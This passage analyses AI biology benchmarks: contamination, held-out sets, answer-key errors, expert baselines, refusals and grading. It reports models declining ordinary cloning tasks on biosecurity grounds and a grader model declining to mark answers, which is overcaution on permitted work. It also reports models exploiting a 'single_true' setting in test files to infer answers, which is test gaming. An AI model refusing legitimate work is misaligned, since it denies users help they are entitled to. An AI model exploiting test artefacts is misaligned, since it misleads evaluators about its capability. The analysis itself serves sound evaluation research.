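Errors in the answer key can look like contamination. Suppose 5% of the items in both the public and held-out parts of a benchmark start with wrong keys, and users report the public errors until the makers have fixed them all, while the held-out errors remain. An uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 80% then scores 80% on the public part and about 76% on the held-out part. That four-point gap is at the limit of what chance could explain across all of LAB-Bench, and a reader might mistake it for slight contamination.

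If a company reports 60% on a private biology test, outsiders also can't judge how difficult the questions are, whether they resemble real laboratory problems, or whether the wording gives the answers away.

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists several levels of access, including compromises between full release and full secrecy such as public questions without answers and private sets that researchers can request. Publishing only the questions would let biologists judge their difficulty and realism. It would also let developers write their own answers and train on them, so the set would no longer be fully held out.

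### Keepers, release dates and rotation

An **independent keeper** would be an organisation that builds neither models nor research agents. It could hold the questions, run every test under the same conditions, and record how often each developer had used the set. It could also let a few outside biologists inspect the answer key in confidence. This arrangement would remove the conflict of interest and make repeated testing visible. The questions would still pass through the developer's servers unless the developer gave the keeper a copy of the model.

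**Timed release** means publishing the private questions after a fixed period, such as a year. Outsiders can then check the answer key, recalculate the old scores and judge the quality of the questions. Once published, the questions can no longer serve as a held-out test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that later models can train on material once it is public, and that a developer may have had private access to some of it before the official date.

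With **rotating items**, the makers regularly retire old questions and add new ones. This deals most directly with wear on the questions, but it needs a steady budget for expert writers. Small batches also make the comparison less precise. If FutureHouse divided its 490 questions into five batches of 98 and used each only once, the gap that chance could explain would grow from four points to about eight. Scores from different batches would be comparable only if the makers checked that the batches were equally hard.

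*Excess Separability* recommends creating a matched twin of a benchmark at the outset, with questions of the same type and difficulty, because making one later is expensive. For LAB-Bench, the question writers could have produced two faults for each protocol and kept one for later. Both questions would still have drawn on the same published protocol, so such a twin would help to detect memorised questions but not memorised sources.

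The three remedies work best together. An independent keeper could use each new batch of questions for one round of testing and publish it a year later, so that the scores would come from new questions and others could check them afterwards. Source leakage would still be possible, because a secret question can be based on a protocol that is already on the web. Avoiding it requires questions based on unpublished laboratory work.

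## Questions written by experts so that they cannot be looked up

Some laboratory knowledge has never been on the web, because scientists learn it at the bench and pass it on in conversation. Questions that depend on such knowledge should be safe from source leakage. OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, both use questions of this kind written by specialists, and have results for several generations of models.

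### How experts write the questions

Scientists often have to interpret an ambiguous result, frequently by eye, and decide what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that the knowledge they use to do this comes from lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than textbooks. OpenAI also has a safety reason for testing such knowledge, because it suspects that practical laboratory skill, especially unwritten know-how and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to cause harm.

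For example, PCR needs a salt solution, which laboratories usually keep frozen. When a tube thaws, the salt can be more concentrated at the bottom than at the top. Experienced workers therefore mix the solution before use, but many written protocols say only to add it. Suppose a scientist writes her own protocol, has a student skip the mixing, and reports that some samples gave plenty of product while others from the same batch gave none. Comparing her protocol with a published one would not reveal the fault, because the published one doesn't mention mixing either.

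Reviewers can check whether a question can be looked up by having someone who hasn't seen the answer key work on it with a search engine for a fixed time, such as half an hour. For the PCR question, that person would soon find a troubleshooting page that lists a dozen possible causes, including the correct one, poor mixing, but gives no reason to prefer it. The test's makers then have to decide whether the question is hard enough to look up.

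The experts' own scores can also help show whether the answers can be looked up. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that specialists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even on questions in their own sub-areas, so they evidently couldn't find most of the answers by searching. OpenAI's published descriptions of its troubleshooting test mention an independent expert review but no search check. OpenAI relies on the fact that the protocols themselves are not online.

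The expert baseline can vary considerably with how the makers combine the experts' answers. The 22.1% is a mean, but OpenAI usually prefers the 80th percentile, a score that only about one expert in five exceeds. For the VCT it uses 31%, because the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. On a third test, 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how, OpenAI takes the experts' most common answer to each question and scores those answers as if one person had given them, which gives 80%. This method tends to give a higher figure than the average expert's score because individual mistakes are often outvoted.

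The choice of baseline can change how a model appears to perform. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) used a baseline of 22.1% for the virology questions, while the company's later system cards use 31%. A model that scored 27% would beat only the earlier baseline.

### TroubleshootingBench

For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out protocols they had used themselves, with exact steps, equipment and reagents. If a protocol came from a publication, the scientist had to significantly change several steps. Each scientist then wrote three questions per protocol, introducing a subtle or realistic error and describing the failed result. After review by independent experts, the test contained 52 protocols and 156 questions, which models answer in free text.

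Like the harmless changes in BioLP-bench, the rule about changing steps makes it harder for a model to find the error by recalling the original publication.

Twelve other PhD scientists took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. In a group of 12, that is roughly the third-best score, so replacing one or two people could have moved it by several points.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended, OpenAI's free-text version of 108 ProtocolQA questions, is a natural comparison because it uses common published protocols. Nineteen PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience provided the baseline. OpenAI called their 54% a consensus score in its April card but the 80th percentile in later cards.

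The scores below come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in mid-2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also covers two other GPT-6 models released that September. The *GPT-5.6 August Update* says that OpenAI runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound.

| | TroubleshootingBench | ProtocolQA Open-Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Scientists' own, not online | Common and published |
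| Questions | 156 | 108 |
| OpenAI's expert threshold | 36.4% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 34.9% |

Earlier results fit the same pattern. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on TroubleshootingBench, and no model in the April card reached 54% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended.

### Leakage or difficulty?

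All four models did worse on ProtocolQA Open-Ended than on TroubleshootingBench. If they were remembering published protocols, they should have done better on it. The results therefore show no sign of leakage, although the difference for any one model is small enough to be due to chance.

The expert baselines make the result more surprising. Experts found the unpublished protocols in TroubleshootingBench much harder than the published ones in ProtocolQA Open-Ended, and their threshold was 18 points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the expert threshold by about 12 points on TroubleshootingBench and missed it by about 10 on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. Leakage from published protocols would instead raise the models' scores relative to the experts' on the published material.

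Part of this may be because the two groups of experts were different people. TroubleshootingBench covers four fields, and a virologist may know little about protein engineering, while a language model has been trained on text about both. The baseline could therefore be low because each expert had to answer questions outside their own field, rather than because the errors were harder to diagnose.

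Differences in grading could also affect the scores. SpaceXAI reported 79.6% for Grok 4.6 on an open-response version of ProtocolQA with the same number of questions, nearly twice GPT-6 Astra's score. The 38-point gap is too large to be chance, and two leading models from the same summer are unlikely to differ that much in ability. The two companies probably use different reference answers or grade with different strictness. If OpenAI's grader rejects many sound alternative answers, such as the longer primers in the first PCR example, OpenAI's reported scores are low partly because the highest attainable score is low. An expert baseline helps only if the same grader marked the experts' answers in the same way.

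These other differences could still hide leakage. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol remembers the altered step in 10% of the ProtocolQA questions and relies on reasoning for the rest. By the formula given earlier for the comparison shortcut, its score without that memory would be about 37% instead of 43.5%. It would be further behind the experts, but the table would otherwise look the same.

A better experiment would have the same scientists write matched questions on published and unpublished protocols, and the same panel answer both. Experts and models would then face the same change in difficulty, so a larger gain for models than for experts on the published half would suggest leakage. For now, difficulty, the choice of experts and grading explain the difference between OpenAI's two tests better than leaked protocols do.

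### Nearly saturated at 48%

OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench, which it says may be approaching saturation. This seems odd, since the best models get only about half the questions right. OpenAI first suggested saturation when GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5, but said the drop could also be noise.

Noise could well explain the differences between the four models' totals in the table. On 156 questions, two models with the same true accuracy of about 48% can score 11 points apart by chance. The true margin is probably wider, because the questions come in groups of three about the same protocol. A model that doesn't understand a protocol may fail all three of its questions, so they provide less information than three questions about different protocols.

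A tie at 48% shows that the benchmark is saturated, rather than that the models have stagnated, only if the highest attainable score is not much higher. OpenAI could check this by asking experts to review the questions that every strong model fails. If the experts agree with the models' answers on many of those questions, the test is close to its ceiling.

TroubleshootingBench has little remaining use as a safety test. OpenAI treats a score above the expert threshold as one sign that a model might help a novice, and all four models already score above it, so a rise from 48% to 70% wouldn't change that conclusion.

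### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the VCT in 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says that 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions. Each question presents a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model must select all the true statements and no false ones, and it gets no partial credit.

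SecureBio has since added other text-only tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with certain human viruses. Both are modeled on the VCT. World Class Bio, by contrast, has 96 questions that require free-text answers on topics only a handful of specialists know well, and graders score each answer against a rubric.

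When the VCT was released, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, twice the specialists' average, and outperformed 94% of them on questions in their own specialities. The table shows later OpenAI models' scores in SecureBio's tests. The GPT-5.5 figures are for a pre-release version that SecureBio tested in April 2026. Most of the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. That model's HPCT score and all the GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's September card.

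| | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% |
| MBCT | 56.2% | about 60% | – |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | about 68% | 61.6% |

SecureBio compares each expert with the model on the questions that expert answered. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the VCT, MBCT and HPCT. Previously, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten every expert on the VCT. On World Class Bio, one expert did better than GPT-5.5 but had answered only two questions.

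Small differences in the table mean little. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points. It ran the test at least ten times, and the margin probably describes how much the score varied between runs. That margin is far too narrow to account for the choice of questions, since a different set of 322 equally hard questions could easily have moved the score by five points. The World Class Bio results are even less certain. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives 59.7% for GPT-5.5, six points above SecureBio's April figure, perhaps because the released model or the test set-up was different.

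### Far above the experts, with room to spare

The VCT's time to expert level, one of the two measures of shelf-life introduced earlier, was zero months, because a model had already passed the average specialist on the day the test came out. That is the lowest possible score, but the test continued to measure progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8%, which is 14 points above o3. The difference is larger than chance would explain, and 42 points of the scale remain.

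By contrast, experts scored 79% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, so a model that matched them had only 21 points left to gain. A low expert baseline leaves more room to rank models that score above it.

It matters whether those 42 points come from hard questions or bad answer keys. Ho and Berg doubted that half the test could be unanswerable, and later scores support them.

With all-or-nothing scoring, however, a small error rate on individual statements can lower the score substantially. If a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability *q*⁶.

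| Statements judged correctly | Questions earning the point |
|---|---|
| 78% | 23% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 98% | 89% |

On these assumptions, specialists who average 22% judge almost four in five statements correctly, and GPT-5.5 judges about nine in ten correctly, so the headline score understates how much both know.

Errors in the answer key compound in the same way. If the key were wrong on 5% of the statements, a faultless model would match it completely on only 74% of the questions, and GPT-6 Astra would have 16 points of headroom instead of 42. If the key were wrong on 10%, a faultless model would score 53%. GPT-6 Astra has already scored higher than that, so the key's error rate must be below 10% unless the model shares many of the key's mistakes.

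Questions about unwritten experience are especially open to dispute. In the thawed salt solution example, one true-or-false statement might be "Repeating the experiment with the same tube would probably give a better result." One biologist would agree because the tube will have been shaken by then, while another would disagree because the solution for the first samples came from the top, leaving the rest too concentrated. Both can cite years of experience, and no paper settles the matter. People qualified to check the answer key are even harder to find for World Class Bio, because only a few people know each subject.

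World Class Bio was not at its ceiling in April, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored at least eight points more than either figure for GPT-5.5. Scores on the HPCT seem to have plateaued. Three generations of OpenAI models scored within two points of each other, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores within one point of each other for the five leading models. The models could all be failing the same difficult third of the test, or that third could contain many faulty items. Counting how many top models disagree with each answer key, as Land and Bikel did, would help to tell which.

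SecureBio has also revised the VCT. According to Reflection AI, the second version, from July 2026, has 279 questions. Experts score 21.1% on the 107 that need no image, close to their average on the whole original test. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on the new version and 57.8% on the old one. Removing faulty questions should raise a strong model's score, so the nearly equal scores may mean that there were few to remove. SecureBio may also have replaced easy questions with harder ones, which could have offset any gain.

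### Answers that come from an experiment

A test can avoid disputes between experts by taking its answers from unpublished measurements. OpenAI introduced several tests of this kind in September 2026. One uses measurements by the company Velocity Bio of how 411 single changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, affect its function. The model receives about half of the measurements and has to predict the rest. OpenAI left the best-known changes out of the set to be predicted, because published research might have revealed their effects.

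The score, called *R*², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 and GPT-6 Astra 0.40, both below OpenAI's provisional warning threshold of 0.60, which it based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The measurements contain errors too, so even a faultless model would score below 1. The test also covers a much narrower skill than troubleshooting, since it asks for a number rather than the cause of a failure.

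A test that uses unpublished data can still contain clues to the answers in its own files. In an older OpenAI test, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, and wasn't told that exactly one always did. OpenAI found that some trial versions of its models had inferred this from a setting in the test's software whose name contained "single_true". It has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

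### What refusals do to the record

AI companies train their models to decline some biological questions, and models differ in how often they do. GPT-5.5 answered every question on the VCT and MBCT. Claude Opus 4 declined more than half of the MBCT and more than 90% of the HPCT, and GPT-5.4 declined 35% of the HPCT. SecureBio scores models only on the questions they answer. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on both the MBCT and the HPCT by this measure, but its HPCT score is based on less than a tenth of the questions.

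A model declines questions that look dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the rest, so the questions it answers are not a random sample. If it declines a share *f* of a test and gets a share *a* of the remainder right, its score with no refusals could be anywhere from *a*(1 − *f*) to *a*(1 − *f*) + *f*. The lower limit assumes that it would have got every declined question wrong, and the upper limit assumes that it would have got them all right. The table applies these limits to SecureBio's April results for World Class Bio.

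| | Declined | Score on the rest | Possible score on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | 47–63% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | 53–69% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | 48–64% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51–55% |

Of the four models, GPT-5.5 has the lowest score on the questions it answered, but its range overlaps with all the others. The lower score could be due to weaker knowledge or to attempting questions that its predecessors declined, and these results can't distinguish between the two. For a model that declines 90% of a test and gets 80% of the rest right, the range would run from 8% (if every declined question counts as wrong) to 98% (if every one counts as right).

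OpenAI handles refusals differently. Its September card reports one score for the unadjusted answers and another that counts every refusal as a success. The middle column below adds a score that excludes refusals, as SecureBio would calculate it, assuming that no refusal earned a point in the first column.

| GPT-6 Astra | Threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
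| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Virology questions | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Unwritten know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |

On the first three tests, GPT-6 Astra stays on the same side of the threshold however OpenAI counts refusals. On the fourth, it declined 16 of the 60 questions, enough to move its score from well below the experts' to well above it depending on the counting method.

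Refusals can also make a model appear more capable. GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score on TroubleshootingBench is 15 points above the 48.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its unadjusted score is almost identical to Sol's. GPT-6 Astra declined noticeably more questions than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

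A fairer comparison would use only the questions that every model answered. This would be easy to calculate from the full results, but including a model like Claude Opus 4 would leave few questions. Developers can also give evaluators a version of the model without refusal training, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two versions may differ in other ways. On the SHP2 test, the version of GPT-6 Astra without refusal training scored 0.35, slightly below the standard model.

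How to count a refusal depends on what the score is for. A biologist choosing an assistant should count it as a failure, because a refusal doesn't help them work out why an experiment failed. A safety team trying to rule out dangerous knowledge should assume the model knew the answer.

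## LABBench2: the same tasks in a harder form

The company Edison Scientific released LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, on 5 February 2026. A model can solve many of the benchmark's tasks only by looking something up, and much of the difficulty lies in finding the right document and the right detail inside it. This is almost the reverse of the approach taken by OpenAI and SecureBio, which wrote questions whose answers are hard to look up.

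Laurent and colleagues designed LABBench2 to be harder than the original benchmark while covering similar work. It had 1,892 tasks at launch, and the May version of their paper counts 1,912. About 1,510 of the questions are distinct, because each question about a figure or table appears in three versions.

### What changed in the tasks

In LABBench2, the model has to produce its own answer instead of choosing from options, and a model grader or a program marks it. LitQA3, the 168-question successor to LitQA2, consists mostly of new questions, plus some old ones that Laurent and colleagues reworded to work without options.

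FigQA2 has 101 questions about figures, all of them new. A hypothetical question might ask for a yeast's growth rate at 30 °C, using a bar chart of its growth rates at five temperatures. In image mode, the model receives only the chart with the question, as in LAB-Bench. In PDF mode, it receives the whole paper and has to find the chart. In retrieval mode, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well. The question writers had to ensure that the paper's text did not also give the answer. TableQA2 has 100 questions in the same three modes.

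SeqQA2, which covers DNA and protein sequences, has a similar choice of modes. LAB-Bench put every sequence in the prompt, but biologists usually have sequences in a file or download them from a database. Where the task permits, SeqQA2 can provide the sequence in the prompt or as a file, or leave the model to retrieve it. The 400 tasks come from 20 templates, each filled in with 20 different sequences or sets of data.

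ProtocolQA2 has 125 items, each using a protocol with an inserted error. The protocols are longer and more complex than those in the original ProtocolQA, and in some items the model has to find the error in a formatted document such as a PDF. Some items use the question writers' own unpublished protocols, which at first protected those items from source leakage, but Laurent and colleagues do not say how many.

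To pick the databases for DbQA2, the team used a language model to work out where the data in 1,000 recent biology preprints came from or went to. They chose 43 sources from the most common databases and their own experts' suggestions, and the finished set has 86 questions. They used obscure records to keep models from answering from memory. This seems to have worked, as GPT-5.2 got only six questions (7%) right without tools.

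Three categories are new. PatentQA (121 questions) and TrialQA (120) require the model to find a particular patent or clinical trial. In SourceQuality (150), the model must explain why a panel of medical experts left a named study out of a systematic review. This is meant to test scientific judgement, but the experts' reasons are in the published reviews, so a model with web search could copy the answer.

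### Checking answers by simulation

Many sequence tasks have more than one right answer. For example, dozens of primer pairs might copy a given 500-letter stretch of DNA, and an answer key that listed only one pair would exclude the others. Laurent and colleagues therefore wrote programs, called verifier functions, to test the model's design. For primers, the program simulates the PCR. It can find where each primer matches the DNA, check that the two primers face each other, and work out which stretch they would copy.

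CloningQA takes this furthest. Each of LAB-Bench's cloning questions dealt with one narrow point in a project, whereas CloningQA requires a complete plan, including every piece of DNA, every enzyme and every step. The plans use three standard methods:

- Restriction-ligation cloning cuts DNA at specific short sequences and joins the cut ends.
- Gibson assembly joins fragments whose ends overlap.
- Golden Gate cloning uses enzymes that cut just beside the sequence they recognise, so that several fragments can join in a set order.

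The model writes its plan in a simple formal language. A program then checks the individual parts and simulates the whole plan to see whether it produces the required DNA.

A simulation gives the same result every time and can pass a sound design that the question writer never thought of. But it tests only what its developers programmed it to test. It might pass two primers that match the DNA perfectly but fail in the tube because they stick to each other, and it might fail a good plan because of a mistake in the formal language. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on how reliable the verifiers are. A simulation also can't detect whether a model memorised a design.

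### The first results

Laurent and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, first on their own and then with tools, mainly web search and code execution. Every model scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench.

Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard averages scores across the benchmark's 15 parts, counting each figure and table mode as a separate part.

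| Model | Without tools | With tools and high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.2 came fourth of the five without tools and first with them, so the ranking depends heavily on the setting. The gains of 15 to 26 points are approximate because the averages with tools cover 14 of the 15 parts, and the higher reasoning effort may account for some of the improvement.

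The next table gives the best score on each part. The last column shows roughly how far apart two equally good models could score by chance, using the earlier formula for ties.

| Part | Items | Best score | Gap that chance could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableQA2, image | 100 | 95.0% | 6 points |
| TrialQA | 120 | 93.3% | 6 points |
| PatentQA | 121 | 90.9% | 7 points |
| SourceQuality | 150 | 90.0% | 7 points |
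| TableQA2, PDF | 100 | 88.0% | 9 points |
| LitQA3 | 168 | 85.1% | 8 points |
| TableQA2, retrieval | 100 | 70.0% | 13 points |
| FigQA2, image | 101 | 66.3% | 13 points |
| FigQA2, PDF | 101 | 64.4% | 13 points |
| ProtocolQA2 | 125 | 61.6% | 12 points |
| DbQA2 | 86 | 45.3% | 15 points |
| SeqQA2 | 400 | 44.2% | 7 points |
| FigQA2, retrieval | 101 | 42.6% | 14 points |
| SuppQA2 (supplementary files) | 125 | 36.8% | 12 points |
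| CloningQA | 14 | 35.7% | 35 points |

Some parts of LABBench2 were nearly saturated at release. When a model reads 95 of 100 tables correctly, a better one can gain at most five points, which is smaller than the difference chance alone could produce. The true margin of error for SeqQA2 is probably wider than seven points because its questions come in related groups, as in TroubleshootingBench.

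Besides raising scores on papers, patents and clinical trials, tools greatly improved scores on SeqQA2 and CloningQA and narrowed the gaps between models on both. Laurent and colleagues suspect that code execution was responsible. In 2024 Rodriques had predicted that the right tools would raise scores on LAB-Bench's paper, sequence, database and supplementary-file questions. The prediction held up well for papers and sequences, but the best models still failed more than half the database questions in DbQA2 and the supplementary-file questions in SuppQA2. Even after reaching the right site, a model may have to choose among several database records with similar names or read a supplementary file in one of many formats.

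FigQA2 helps show which steps are difficult. GPT-5.2 has the best score in all three modes, with 67 correct answers out of 101 when given the image, 65 when given the full paper and 43 when it had to find the paper. Having to pick out the figure from the paper lowered its score by only 2 answers, and having to find the paper lowered it by another 22. Even when given the image, it misread the figure in a third of the questions, unless some of the answer keys are wrong.

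Models did very badly when they had to retrieve sequences themselves, even with tools. When they were given the sequence, scores were only slightly better with it in the prompt than in a file. On CloningQA, however, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with files, probably because the sequences often exceed 3,000 letters. GPT-5.2 Pro's file scores are artificially low because OpenAI's interface did not accept the file types.

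In June 2026 the test library Inspect Evals published results from a repeat of part of the experiment with GPT-5.2, and the figures were similar to those of Laurent and colleagues.

| GPT-5.2 | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA3, with tools | 81.5% | 79.9% |
| FigQA2, image, no tools | 56.4% | 52.5% |
| ProtocolQA2, file, with tools | 41.6% | 44.7% |
| CloningQA, in the prompt, with tools | 28.6% | 28.6% |
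| SeqQA2, retrieval, no tools | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| DbQA2, no tools | 7.0% | 5.8% |

The largest difference is about four points, well within chance variation. The repeat did expose a weakness of model graders, because the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined to mark nine of the 168 LitQA3 answers, and the published score leaves them out. Counting them would put the score between 76% and 81%, depending on how many were right.

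### What 14 cloning questions can show

CloningQA has only 14 questions, so each is worth about seven percentage points. In the repeat, GPT-5.2 got four right, a score of 29% with a margin of error running from about 4% to 53%. One model would have to solve about six more questions than another for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. Running the same 14 scenarios in a different mode shows how models handle files or retrieval, but adds little variety to the cloning problems.

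Refusals make the result even harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the questions on biosecurity grounds, although they are ordinary cloning tasks. It therefore attempted eight or nine questions and solved about half of them.

The leaderboard ranking is unstable. In June, Gemini 3 Pro led on cloning in the version published by Laurent and colleagues, with 42.9% (six of 14 questions). By August, Opus 4.6 led with 35.7% (five of 14). The number of test runs had not changed, but the August version averaged repeat runs, which probably explains the new leader.

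Extreme scores on such a small set can still support conclusions. A model that solved all 14 problems could very probably solve at least four in five of the same kind, and one that solved none could probably solve fewer than one in five. The best scores so far show that early 2026 models could not reliably plan a cloning experiment from start to finish, but they do not show which model was best at it. Weighting every part equally in an average makes this problem worse, because one cloning question then counts as much as 29 SeqQA2 questions. A separate benchmark for cloning design, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), appeared in October.

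### Why lower scores need not mean a longer shelf-life

The drop of 26 to 46 points shows that LABBench2 was harder for the models of early 2026, though part of the drop has little to do with how well the models understand biology. How long the benchmark stays useful depends on how fast scores rise.

Removing the answer options lowers scores by itself. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions in a test without seeing any options, and picks at random among four options on the rest. It scores 55% on average with the options and 40% without them. The 15-point drop comes entirely from losing the random picks that were correct. A model that can often pick the right answer from a list but not produce it would lose even more.

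Laurent and colleagues also replaced most of the questions, so the comparison reflects changes in both format and difficulty. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same models the old questions without answer options and the new questions with them. The published comparison covers only whole categories.

Much of the remaining difficulty lies in finding documents. GPT-5.2 scores 43% on FigQA2 when it has to find the paper and about 64% when it is given the PDF. A new search tool that found every paper might therefore raise the first score to about 64% without any improvement in how the model reads figures. Search produced the same kind of gain for GPT-5.4 on LitQA2. Tasks that require exact calculation or reading an ambiguous figure may stay difficult for longer, although code execution has already removed some of that difficulty.

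LAB-Bench results can be used to estimate roughly how much longer a benchmark stays useful when models start with lower scores. The ProtocolQA scores reported earlier rose from 48% to 79% in 16 months, or about two points a month. At that pace, models would make up a 26-point drop in 13 months and a 46-point drop in about two years. It would take much less time if a single improvement in search raised scores in several categories.

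The other measure of shelf-life, months to expert level, does not apply yet because Laurent and colleagues report no human scores for LABBench2. A score of 60% could be far below or far above what a biologist would achieve given a day and a web browser.

### Scores since the spring

The LABBench2 results in Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* cover nine models and were last updated in March 2026. They do not include the later scores, which come from Google.

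Google DeepMind's August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), gives LABBench2 scores for four models. Google published another table when it launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and the browser company Tabbit transcribed it in *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026). The three scores that appear in both tables match.

| Model | LABBench2 score published by Google |
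|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 76.1% |

Google is therefore the source of its competitors' scores as well as its own. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a LABBench2 score for these models.

The 86.2% score is about 25 points above the 60.9% that led the original leaderboard about half a year earlier, but the two may not be comparable. The tables give one figure per model without identifying the categories or modes it covers. The August card states whether models had tools for a test on scientific charts, but not whether they had them for LABBench2.

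The choice of parts could account for the whole difference. Averaging the best score on each of the 15 parts in the original results gives 67%, while averaging only LitQA3, PatentQA, TrialQA, SourceQuality and the three TableQA2 modes gives 87%. A company that tested only those seven parts could have reported a figure as high as Google's in March. Reaching that figure on all 15 would have required real progress on databases, figures and cloning. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), on an AI agent for analysing biological data, names LABBench2 as one of its two main benchmarks but uses only the database and sequence questions, which were among the hardest, so an overall "LABBench2 score" from that report would measure something quite different.

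Comparisons within Google's tables are safer if Google used one method throughout. In those tables, scores rise ten points over three versions of Gemini Flash, including four points between the August and September models. If the scores cover all 1,912 tasks, a gap of up to about two points between leading models could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash would then be roughly level with Opus 5 but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the benchmark could still separate strong models seven months after its release. If the scores cover only 500 tasks, the margin would be about 4.5 points, and the gaps between all three models could be due to chance.

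### Nothing held back

FutureHouse withheld a fifth of LAB-Bench, but neither the LABBench2 paper nor the release announcement mentions a held-out set. The public dataset appears to be complete. When Inspect Evals repeated the evaluation on the public files, it found 168 LitQA3 questions, 125 ProtocolQA2 questions and 14 cloning questions, the same numbers as in the paper.

The models in the original results are unlikely to have trained on the new questions, because most or all of those models predate the release, but later models may have. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) and the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash both give a knowledge cut-off of March 2026, at least three weeks after the questions went online, although both add that the model's knowledge of some fields may stop in January 2025. Item leakage was therefore possible, but there are no held-out questions to check whether it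 happened. The unpublished protocols have also lost most of their protection, because the dataset now includes altered copies of them.

To guard against test-time leakage, testers have to block the sites that host the dataset and record which pages the model opens, because a closed-book run would make the retrieval tasks pointless.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial that might help with future tests. It runs a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a cryptographic "box", so the questions can't be used to prepare later models. The company warns that results on questions a model has already seen can be trusted only to an extent. This caution applies to Google's own LABBench2 scores if the questions were in the training data.

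Edison Scientific would need new questions to use such a system. SeqQA2 would be the easiest part to renew, because new sequences can go into the same 20 templates and the programs that mark the answers already exist. A model that did much better on the old sequences than on the new ones would probably have memorised some of the old ones. Biologists would have to write new protocol and figure questions by hand. Retrieval questions would be harder to keep secret, because a model that searches the web reveals part of the question in its search terms.

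## Tasks taken from working scientists and graded by rubric

Four benchmarks from 2026 try to measure how well a model handles work that scientists bring to it, such as adapting a procedure to new equipment or planning a set of DNA constructs. Few of these tasks have one short correct answer, so graders mostly use rubrics.

OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) contains 750 tasks written by 173 scientists. Each scientist had a PhD and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Just over half of the tasks come with files, such as gel images or sequencing data.

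BenchBench-Protocol comes from Benchling, which makes record-keeping software for laboratories. Sivakumar and colleagues compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had edited on Benchling, and turned the differences into 149 questions with rubrics. The model receives each question with the published protocol. Only 14 questions mainly require the model to adapt a procedure, while 38 require it to check a plan, 35 to interpret a result and 29 to find the cause of a failure.

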